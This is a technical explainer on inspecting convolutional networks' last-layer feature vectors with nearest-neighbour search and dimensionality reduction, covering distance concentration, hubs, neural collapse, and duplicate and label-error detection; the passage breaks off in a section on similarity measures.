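# Inspecting the last-layer features of convolutional networks: nearest neighbours and dimensionality reduction compared

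## The last layer and two ways to look at it

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to classify images. It takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "leopard" or "container ship". Just before the classification step, the network reduces the image to a few thousand numbers, called the feature vector. The classification step receives no other information about the image, so the feature vector is a good place to look for what the network has learned. However, people can't interpret it by reading the raw numbers.

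There are two simple ways to inspect the last-layer features of a convolutional network. Nearest-neighbour inspection shows the images whose feature vectors are closest to that of a chosen image. Dimensionality reduction replaces each feature vector with a few coordinates, usually two, so that a whole collection of images can be shown as a scatter plot.

### From pixels to class scores

The usual teaching example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in the yearly competition built on it, programs sorted such photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet's input is a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers.

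Each neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This last rule is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In a convolutional layer, many neurons share one small set of weights, called a filter, and each applies it to a different patch of the input. The outputs of each filter form a grid. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and pooling steps between layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The grids therefore get coarser in later layers, and each number in them depends on a larger part of the picture.

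AlexNet's five convolutional layers are followed by two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The outputs of the second fully connected layer form AlexNet's feature vector, h. Much of the literature calls it "fc7" because it comes from the seventh layer with weights, which is fully connected. "Last layer" here means the layer that produces h, although one more step follows it.

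Other networks compute h in fewer steps. The convolutional part of ResNet-50, a 2015 network still in common use, ends in a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over the 49 positions gives h, a vector of 2,048 numbers. In *Interpretability*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Krishna (2025) diagrams this step, called global average pooling, and the weight matrix that turns the pooled features into class scores.

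That final step is the linear classifier. It computes one score, or logit, for each class:

z = Wh + b

W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per coordinate of h, and b holds one constant per class. For AlexNet, W has 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, about 4.1 million weights. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

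For example, suppose h = (1, 2, 2), b is zero and there are three classes. Let the rows of W be (1, 0, 1) for "cat", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (−1, 1, 0) for "boat". Multiplying each row by h, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives logits of 3, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts "cat". Adding ten to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

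A linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries through the space of feature vectors, so the earlier layers have to place leopards and container ships where such a boundary can separate them. This is much of the reason for the interest in h. A vision transformer, a newer kind of image model that works on a sequence of image patches, can also end in a linear classifier. *Detection, Segmentation, Visualization, and Understanding* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) shows one that averages its output vectors into a single vector and applies a linear layer to get class scores.

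### Why people compare whole vectors

A filter in the first layer acts directly on red, green and blue pixel values, so its weights can be displayed as a small colour picture. In a well-trained network, many of these pictures show clean, smooth patterns. An intermediate layer keeps a spatial layout, so its output can also be displayed as images. *Visualizing and Understanding* (Li, Johnson and Yeung, 2017) shows the output of one such layer, 128 grids of 13 × 13 numbers, as 128 small greyscale images. The 4,096 numbers of fc7 have no spatial layout, and their order only reflects how the software stores them.

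One could still take the coordinates one at a time and ask what each responds to. This sometimes works, but the linear classifier does not guarantee it. If h is replaced by Qh, where Q is any rotation of the feature space, and W is replaced by W times the inverse of Q, every logit stays the same, though each coordinate may now hold a completely different number. The classifier can therefore use a meaningful property of an image that lies along any direction, even one spread over hundreds of coordinates. The coordinate axes do have a special role in the layers that compute h, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and some single units do respond to one recognisable thing. But failing to find meaning in a single coordinate does not show that the whole vector has none.

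Distances between whole vectors do not have this problem, because a rotation leaves them unchanged. People use two measures, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance, also called L2, is the straight-line distance between two vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 for vectors at right angles. Feature vectors straight out of a ReLU contain no negative numbers, so their cosine similarity never falls below 0.

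The two measures can disagree about which image is nearest. We can use the earlier vector, (1, 2, 2), as the query and compare it with two others.

| Vector | Length | Euclidean distance to (1, 2, 2) | Cosine similarity to (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 4) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | 0.89 |

The vector (2, 2, 1) is nearer to the query by Euclidean distance, but (2, 4, 4) is nearer by cosine similarity because it has exactly the query's direction, at twice the length. The measures disagree only because cosine similarity does not depend on length. If all vectors are first rescaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank the neighbours in the same order.

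### Neighbours and maps

Nearest-neighbour inspection searches a reference set of images, which may be the training set or images that the network has never processed. The user first runs the network on every image in the set and stores the feature vectors. They then pick a query image, compute its feature vector, measure the distance from it to every stored vector and display the images with the smallest distances, perhaps the top five or ten. The AlexNet paper has a figure of this kind, with test images in the first column and the closest training images beside them. A person can judge the resulting row of photographs without any training in mathematics. However, each search covers only one query, and the results depend on the reference set. If the set contains no leopards, the nearest neighbours of a leopard will be images of something else.

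Dimensionality reduction starts from the same stored vectors but needs no query. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) describes it as converting high-dimensional points into a "map" of points with two or three coordinates. The aim is to preserve as much of the significant structure as possible, and methods differ in which structure they try to preserve. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, which mainly keeps dissimilar points apart. t-SNE and the later UMAP put more emphasis on keeping very similar points together. The viewer then looks for clusters, gaps and outliers on the map. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* also applies dimensionality reduction to neurons, so that each point represents a neuron instead of an image and the map shows how the neurons relate to each other.

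### How the two came to share a lecture

Van der Maaten and Hinton published t-SNE, the map-drawing method, in November 2008. They intended it for high-dimensional data of all kinds, from the thirty or so variables that describe a cell nucleus to the thousands of pixel intensities in an image. Four years later AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, where an error means that the correct label is missing from the program's five best guesses. This large improvement made people curious about what was in the 4,096 numbers of AlexNet's last-layer feature vector.

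In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy extracted fc7 vectors for 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ran t-SNE on them and drew each photograph at its place on the resulting map. He warned that 4,096 dimensions cannot fit exactly into two, and offered a version with red seams between adjacent pictures whose feature vectors are far apart.

Karpathy also taught on CS231n, Stanford's course on neural networks for computer vision. *Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, a set of third-party notes on the Winter 2016 course, already covers the fc7 vectors and then a t-SNE map. By May 2017, lecture slides by Li, Johnson and Yeung presented nearest neighbours and dimensionality reduction as a pair. After defining the feature vector, the slides cover "Last Layer: Nearest Neighbors" with the AlexNet figure, then "Last Layer: Dimensionality Reduction". The second part introduces PCA as the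 simple algorithm and t-SNE as the more complex one, with Karpathy's map as the example.

Selvaraju reused the Stanford slides at Georgia Tech, with credit, in *Visualizing CNNs*, and Maji and Gan (2024) taught an adapted set at the University of Massachusetts in *Understanding and Visualizing Convolutional Networks*. At Stanford, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2024) kept the 4,096-number vector and its nearest neighbours. In June 2026, *Interpretability* (Krishna and Kamath, 2026) still taught both nearest neighbours and dimensionality reduction with AlexNet as the example, by then under the heading of traditional methods.

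Pairing the two methods is practical because one pass of the network over a reference set supplies the vectors for both. But the slides present them together without comparing them, and Selvaraju's outline can mislead by listing "last layer embeddings" under the question of what individual neurons respond to in images. Neither method can answer that question, because both work on distances or directions that involve the whole vector.

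### The other "feature visualisation"

The phrase "feature visualisation" has two meanings. MathWorks' *Neural network feature visualization* (2019) applies it to nearest neighbours and t-SNE. In much of the research literature, it means making an artificial image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible.

Li, Johnson and Yeung describe how to generate the artificial image. If f(I) is the value of a chosen neuron or class logit on an image I, the method searches for the image that maximises f(I) + R(I), where R(I) is higher for images that look natural. In practice, the search starts from a blank image and repeatedly runs the image through the network, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter f, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. The method is also called gradient ascent, after the search procedure, or activation maximisation.

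The result is a synthesised image that concerns a single unit, whereas neighbours and maps display existing images and compare entire feature vectors. The two kinds of evidence can also mislead for different reasons, since the look of a synthesised image can depend partly on the choice of R, and that of a row of neighbours on which photographs are in the reference set.

### Two questions about both methods

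People may use nearest neighbours or a map to look for evidence of what the network has learned. If the nearest neighbours of a leopard image show leopards in other poses and light, the network has apparently grouped images by meaning. If they show various animals on yellow grass, it may have grouped them by background. Krishna and Kamath classify both methods as "feature-level" interpretability, the study of which features a model has learned during training.

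A person may also want an explanation of a decision, such as why the network called a particular image a leopard. It is easy to move from the first aim to the second without noticing. MathWorks suggests that if a network has high training accuracy but an image's neighbours in feature space come from other classes, the network may have learned to classify by some artefact of the training data. This suggestion uses distances in feature space as evidence about the basis of the network's decisions.

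Krishna and Kamath distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model is doing. A leopard shown beside five other leopards is a highly plausible explanation. To know whether it is faithful, one also has to look at W and b, which produce the logits, and neither the neighbour search nor the map uses them.

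## How distances behave among last-layer features

Nearest-neighbour search and dimensionality reduction both depend on the distances between feature vectors, so neither can reveal more about the features than those distances contain. A neighbour search ranks the distances, and t-SNE and UMAP build their maps from them. PCA does not compute them individually, but it finds the projection that retains as much as possible of the total squared distance between points.

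Distances between feature vectors tend to become similar when the vectors have thousands of coordinates. Training counteracts this by bringing the features of images in the same class closer together, but if it continues long enough, it also moves the classes towards equal distances from each other.

### Distance concentration

The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate. Suppose every coordinate is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With a single coordinate, two points may almost coincide or lie at opposite ends of the range. As coordinates are added, large and small terms balance out, so the sum's typical deviation from its average grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates, while the average grows in proportion to that number. With 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.9% of the average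 distance. Every query still has a nearest neighbour, but it is hardly nearer than any other point. This effect is called distance concentration.

The standard account comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. They call a query unstable, for a chosen margin ε, if most of the data lie within (1 + ε) times the distance to the nearest neighbour. Let D_min and D_max be the distances from the query to the nearest and the farthest point. Beyer and colleagues proved that if the variance of the distance, measured relative to its average, shrinks to zero as dimensions are added, then for every ε > 0

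P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε) · D_min) → 1

This can happen even when the coordinates are not independent. In one of their examples, every coordinate correlated with every other, yet the distances behaved almost exactly as they did for independent coordinates.

The theorem does not give the number of dimensions at which the contrast between distances becomes low, so they also ran simulations with a million points and 1,000 queries. In one dimension, the farthest point was on average about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions this ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in 20 dimensions it was only 4. They also found low contrast in real image data. They reduced about 13,500 colour histograms, which record how much of each colour a picture contains, to 64 numbers each. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance to the nearest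 neighbour.

### Hubs

High dimension also makes some points far more popular as neighbours than others. Let N_k(x) be the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly k neighbours, so the average of N_k is always k. What changes with dimension is how unevenly the places are shared out. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured this by the skewness of N_k:

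S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. The skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points, the hubs, have counts far above the rest. The experiment used 10,000 random points and k = 5.

| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 |

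These values are for Euclidean distance. Switching to cosine distance removed the hubs from the normal data but not from the uniform data.

Hubs arise because a point slightly closer to the centre of the data is also, on average, closer to all the other points. This advantage hardly matters in three dimensions, but it grows with the number of dimensions until the central points appear in a large share of all neighbour lists. When the data form several clusters, hubs tend to lie near their centres. Points that lie far from all the others, called "antihubs", appear in few lists or none.

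In rows of retrieved photographs, a hub is a picture that appears repeatedly under different queries, though it may not especially resemble any of them. An antihub may never appear, however many queries one tries, so a small sample of neighbour lists can misrepresent the reference set.

### Why trained features suffer less

Both effects depend less on the number of coordinates in each vector than on the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Dots on a flat sheet of paper hanging in a room have three coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of two. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that in many fields the intrinsic dimension of the data appears to be much smaller than the number of measurements.

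Beyer and colleagues placed points on a plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions and found that the contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as for ordinary two-dimensional data. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that the skewness of N_k had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. They also shuffled the values within each coordinate, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but removes its relation to the others. This raises the intrinsic dimension without changing the number of coordinates. In one data set with 216 coordinates and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 8.5, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49.

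None of those 50 data sets consisted of features from a convolutional network, so the numbers don't apply directly to last-layer features. These features should still behave similarly, because a trained classifier groups its feature vectors by class, and Beyer and colleagues identify clustered data as a case where nearest neighbours remain meaningful. If the query falls inside a cluster, that cluster is clearly closer than the others, which are all roughly the same distance away.

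They attach two conditions that matter for image features. When a query falls within a cluster, the sensible answer is the whole cluster, because choosing its single nearest member quickly becomes meaningless as dimensions are added. When a query falls outside every cluster, concentration again makes the choice of the nearest cluster less meaningful. So the finding that a leopard's five nearest neighbours are all leopards can be solid, even if their order means little. The neighbours of an image that belongs to none of the trained classes, such as an X-ray given to an ImageNet network, deserve much less trust.

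### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how tight the clusters get when networks keep training after they already classify almost every training image correctly. At that point the loss, the quantity that training minimises, is still above zero, and the network can lower it by becoming more confident. They trained 480 networks of three convolutional types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet.

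They found that the feature vectors and the linear classifier drift towards one simple arrangement. Let C be the number of classes, μ_c the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and μ_G the average of all of them. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies:

- **NC1, no spread within a class.** The within-class covariance, Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, goes to zero. Every training image of a class ends up with nearly the same feature vector.
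- **NC2, equidistant classes.** The centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- **NC3, a classifier that matches the means.** The row of W for class c becomes proportional to μ_c − μ_G, with the same factor for every class.
- **NC4, classification by nearest mean.** The class with the highest logit becomes the class whose mean is closest to h.

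NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the linear classifier is the best possible one for the collapsed features, as Papyan and colleagues proved under two definitions of "best". When the classifier's weight rows are proportional to the centred class means, the highest logit belongs to the class whose centred mean has the largest dot product with h − μ_G. The squared distance between two vectors a and b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b. Since all centred means have the same length, the class with the largest dot product also has the nearest mean, which is NC4.

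They measured NC1 as Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_B is the covariance of the class means and † marks a pseudoinverse. This is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. This ratio fell during training and kept falling well after the training error reached zero. They checked NC4 on test images, where the classifier also disagreed less and less often with the nearest-mean rule.

Part of the theory behind this treats each training image's feature vector as free to move anywhere. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) review proofs that the best solution under this assumption is the collapsed one. They also point out that the images then play no role, and the labels alone determine the arrangement. Tight clusters of training images are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what the images have in common, since a network flexible enough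 to memorise arbitrary labels could also produce them.

### C equidistant classes on a flat map

The value −1/(C − 1) in NC2 follows from the fact that the centred means of C equally large classes add up to zero. If the means also have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, t, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)t. Setting this to zero gives t = −1/(C − 1). No set of C vectors can have a lower cosine for every pair, so the smallest angle between any two means is as large as possible. The means form an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four, and the higher-dimensional equivalent, a regular simplex, for more.

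The cosines can be negative, even for ReLU outputs, because subtracting μ_G moves the origin to the centre of the class means.

A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far from one another. The only point in the plane equally far from all three is the centre of their triangle, which is closer to the corners than they are to each other. Among any four points in a plane, the largest distance is at least √2 times the smallest. A flat map of ten equidistant classes therefore has to show some classes closer together than others. It might put cats beside dogs and far from trucks, or cats beside trucks, but neither layout would reflect a real difference in the distances between class means.

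The same limit applies to PCA, where it can be calculated exactly. The centred means of C collapsed classes vary equally in C − 1 directions, so the first two principal components capture 2/(C − 1) of the variance of the means.

| Classes | Cosine between centred means | Angle | Variance in the first two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° | 100% |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 22% |
| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° | 2% |
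| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° | 0.2% |

With 1,000 classes, a two-dimensional PCA map discards 99.8% of the variation between class means. Which two directions it keeps is also arbitrary, because all the directions have nearly equal variance and small irregularities determine which rank highest. t-SNE has a similar problem. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that its output is highly unstable on nearly equidistant points.

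The class means can form a simplex only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of coordinates in the feature vector (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026, *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*). AlexNet, with 1,000 classes and 4,096 coordinates, meets this condition, but a network with 20,000 classes and 2,048 coordinates would not. Collapse still happens beyond the limit, but the class means settle into other geometric figures, in which some pairs of classes must be closer than others.

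### How far real networks collapse

Many networks in ordinary use stop well short of complete collapse, and the difficulty of the task makes a large difference. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, compare the typical distance of an image's feature vector from its class mean with the length of that mean. The ratio was 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST. For ImageNet they cite a ratio of 0.3285, from earlier work by Cui and others. At that ratio, the feature vectors of two images of the same class lie about 0.46 times the length of the class mean apart, so much variation remains within each class.

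In the ImageNet measurements, classes that the network often gets wrong were also more spread out than easy ones, and the classifier's weight vectors for easy classes were separated by wider angles. Zhu and colleagues attribute the incomplete collapse to the difficulty of the task and to modern training practices. Developers usually stop training when performance on held-out images levels off, and they train on randomly altered copies of the images, which adds variation within each class. Papyan and colleagues used no such alterations.

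A test of networks under standard training supports the same conclusion. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in a ResNet-50 on two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA, and reports no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. But collapse doesn't need to be complete for the geometry to matter. According to *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on detecting images unlike the training data, trends towards collapse appear across diverse architectures well before that point.

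With long training on small images, the spread within classes can almost vanish while the distances between classes remain somewhat uneven. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks, not convolutional ones, for 300 passes through the data. NC1, which measures the spread within classes, fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on the 100-class version. Their NC2 measure, which is zero when the classes form a perfect simplex and so are equally far apart, fell only from 1.01 and 1.27, respectively, to 0.19 in both cases.

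Nearly all of these figures describe training images, and it is less clear whether test images also collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that collapses on its training images but not on test images, whereas Yang and colleagues cite work by Galanti and others that found collapse on test images and even on new classes. The findings are compatible if the spread on new images shrinks without disappearing. Collapse on the training set also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on new images. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that training produces both collapse and accurate predictions, but only for data whose classes are already well separated.

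The choice of reference set matters. A map of training images may show well-separated clusters simply because the network has fitted their labels. Held-out images are a better guide to how the network groups images it has not been trained on.

### What the last layer keeps

The training loss depends only on how well the network separates the labels. A leopard in a tree and a leopard on the ground have the same label, so nothing in the loss keeps their last-layer features apart, and NC1 describes how the distance between them shrinks toward zero. Relations between classes can fade too. Leopards look far more like jaguars than like container ships, but in a fully collapsed network all three classes are equally far apart. If leopards and jaguars are neighbours on a map of ImageNet features, either the collapse is incomplete or their closeness is an accident of the layout.

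A last-layer unit that outputs zero for every image of a class adds nothing to the distance between two images of that class. In the experiments by Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, on average 24% of the 4,096 last-layer units output zero for every training image of a given class on CIFAR-10, and 56% did on CIFAR-100. Most of these units were active for other classes, so they still help to tell classes apart.

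A distinction that has shrunk may still be present. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five for training and could still recover the original ten from the last-layer features with 93% accuracy on test images. A neighbour search can pick up such distinctions because it depends only on the order of the distances, not their size. For the same reason, it can also rank images by differences that are mostly noise. When two visibly different images have almost identical feature vectors, earlier layers may still have represented the difference.

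## Nearest-neighbour inspection

The images a neighbour search returns depend on the layer, whether its vectors are rescaled, the similarity measure, the reference set and the number of images displayed, k.

### From a query to a row of images

Nearest-neighbour inspection usually uses features from the last layer. An earlier layer can give different neighbours for the same query, because it may still separate images to which the last layer gives nearly the same features.

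The network also has to run in inference mode rather than training mode. AlexNet's training used dropout, which randomly sets each neuron's output to zero with probability one half on every pass. If dropout stays on, the same photograph produces a different feature vector each time, and possibly different neighbours.

The next decision is whether to divide every vector by its length. Without this step, which images are nearest can depend heavily on the measure. Suppose the query's feature vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the reference set holds three images.

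| Image | Feature vector | Length | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 24 |
| B | (6, 8) | 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 50 |
| C | (12, 5) | 13 | 9.06 | 0.86 | 56 |

Euclidean distance ranks the images A, B, C. Cosine similarity ranks them B, A, C, because B has the same direction as the query. The dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, ranks them C, B, A. The squared Euclidean distance from a query to an image x includes the term ‖x‖², which penalizes long vectors. The dot product has no such term, so it tends to rank long vectors higher. If we first divide every vector by its length, all three measures rank the images B, A, C.

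The simplest search compares the query with every stored vector. Storing a vector of 4,096 four-byte numbers for each of AlexNet's 1.2 million training images takes almost 20 gigabytes. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* calls comparing these vectors inefficient and suggests compressing them into short binary codes. For very large collections, people now build an index, a data structure that speeds up the search. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, used one to search about 407 million images. Many indexes are fast because they skip most of the collection, so they can miss a true nearest neighbour.

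Finally, the user displays the k closest images, ideally with their distances and labels, though the labels can be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect and that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class. One photograph of a suspension bridge was originally labelled "pier". If it appeared among the neighbours of another suspension bridge, it would look like a mistake by the network, even though the match is good.

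### Matching objects across very different pixels

The AlexNet figure shows five test images, each with the six training images whose fc7 vectors are closest to its own in Euclidean distance. The retrieved images generally don't match the test image pixel by pixel. For example, the retrieved dogs and elephants appear in a variety of poses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton contrast this with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild images without labels. Autoencoders applied to raw pixels tend to retrieve images with similar patterns of edges, whether or not the objects match.

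Later measurements support what the figure suggests. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) searched CIFAR-10 training images for the nearest neighbour of each test image. They checked whether the neighbour belonged to the class that the network had predicted for the test image. With raw pixels and Euclidean distance, it did for only 26% of test images, compared with about 10% by chance. With last-layer features, it did for 75% using a small convolutional network and 100%, after rounding, using the larger MobileNetV2.

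The network is trained to separate the classes, so when an image's nearest neighbours share its class, this mainly confirms that the training worked. The elephant images retrieved using AlexNet's features are more informative because the elephants' poses vary, which suggests that pose has little effect on the distances between their feature vectors.

### Duplicates between training and test images

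Searching with every test image as a query can uncover faults in the data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, drawn from a larger collection gathered through web image searches. If the same photograph is in both the training and test sets, a network can classify the test copy correctly by memorising the training copy.

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for test images that duplicate or nearly duplicate training images. They trained a small convolutional network on each training set, took the feature vectors from its global average pooling layer, rescaled them to length 1 and found the nearest training image for every test image. One annotator then went through the pairs in order of increasing distance. The screen showed both images, the distance between their feature vectors and a picture of the pixel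 differences. The annotator marked each pair as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate (the same camera shot, processed differently), very similar or different, and stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

The search found training-set duplicates for 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. Counting duplicates within the test sets as well, 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 were affected. Most of the duplicates were near-duplicates, which a check for identical pixels would have missed.

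The convolutional network ResNet-110 misclassified 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images but only 2.9% of those with a duplicate in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 5.3% and 0%. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.41 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

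Duplicates do not always matter this much. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that, for networks trained on one very large collection and tested on others, removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely affected the results.

The number of duplicates also depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. Barz and Denzler cite a count of 8% for CIFAR-10 by Recht and others, more than twice their own. Barz and Denzler had a person check the pairs because a fixed distance threshold would have caught most duplicates but also many false ones. Ramos and colleagues automated the decision with strict thresholds, calling a pair identical at a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more and near-identical from 0.95. In their trial, this produced almost no false matches, but the lower threshold caught only 16% of the copies that they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered.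 They still found overlaps of up to 10% in widely used image collections.

A classifier's last-layer features are not always the best for finding copies of a photograph. Training moves the features of different photographs of the same class closer together, which makes it harder to tell a copy from another photograph of the same kind of object. Ramos and colleagues compared the feature vectors of a 152-layer ResNet with those of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Both models found every unaltered copy in a set of 31,783 photographs, but CLIP found more of the recoloured and pixelated copies.

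### Finding wrong labels

An image's label may be wrong if most of the image's neighbours have a different label. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a method that starts with this check. The method accepts an image's label if it matches the majority label among the k nearest neighbours, then trains a classifier on the images with accepted labels and applies it to the rest.

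Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, use distances instead of a vote. Let a be the distance from an image to the nearest image with the same label, and b the distance to the nearest image with a different label. The score is

s = b² / (a² + b²)

If an image labelled "jaguar" lies 0.4 from the nearest other jaguar and 0.1 from the nearest leopard, its score is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.06. Images with low scores go to the top of a list for a person to check. The method ranks duplicates and off-topic images in a similar way. In nine of twelve comparisons, human experts confirmed significantly more faults among the top 50 images on a list than among 50 random ones.

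Their experiments, which mainly used vision transformers, also show that which features work best depends on the type of fault. On a collection with artificial faults, they measured average precision, which is 100% when every fault ranks above every sound image. Features from a network trained on ImageNet labels reached 63% for wrong labels and 25% for near-duplicates. Features trained without labels on the collection itself reached 25% for wrong labels and 47% for near-duplicates.

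The length of training can matter even more. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on versions of CIFAR-10 with known shares of wrong labels, then counted the training images whose ten nearest neighbours mostly had a different label (*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, 2026).

| Wrong labels | Flagged after 2 passes through the data | Flagged after 40 passes |
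|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| 20.3% | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| 39.4% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| 58.4% | 84.9% | 25.0% |

After two passes, the vote gave a good estimate of the number of wrong labels when there were few. When most labels were wrong, the estimate was too high, because even a correctly labelled image then has mostly mislabelled neighbours. After 40 passes, the network had learned to predict nearly all the wrong labels. By then, a leopard labelled "jaguar" would lie among the jaguars, and the vote would wrongly support its label. One would expect this from neural collapse, in which training images cluster by their given label, right or wrong.

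Comparing last-layer features can also miss wrong labels in convolutional networks. Li and colleagues compared each image's feature vector in a ConvNeXt-T with the average vector of every class. After 40 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 images with 40% wrong labels, this comparison found almost none of the errors. Their own method, which uses gradients from several late layers, still found 61%. It worked much less well when they restricted it to the final features and output probabilities, which suggests that earlier layers hold information about the true class that the last layer has lost.

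Agreement among neighbours is weak evidence that a label is correct if the network has trained on that label for a long time. It is safer to search with a copy of the network saved early in training, or with a network that did not train on the images being checked. Disagreement also needs checking, because on a clean version of CIFAR-100, the vote after two passes flagged 10% of the images although none of the labels were wrong.

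*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses features from inside a convolutional network to find mislabelled images without a neighbour search. The method models each class's features as a Gaussian distribution and flags images that fit another class's distribution better than their labelled class's. In one example with medical images, further training on the corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%.

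### Testing the measures of similarity

People also show neighbours to explain individual predictions, as in "this is a cat because it resembles these training images of cats". Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 measures for choosing the training example to show. Nine of them apply Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the dot product to the raw input, the last-layer features or the activations of all hidden layers joined into one vector.

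The other five use gradients of the loss. The gradient for one example lists, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the loss on that example changes as the weight changes. If two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, a small training step on one also lowers the loss on the other.

Hanawa and colleagues ran experiments on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using seven neural networks and six logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers applied directly to the input. For each combination, they trained the model ten times and used 500 test examples as queries each time. They applied three tests, which they describe as minimal requirements.

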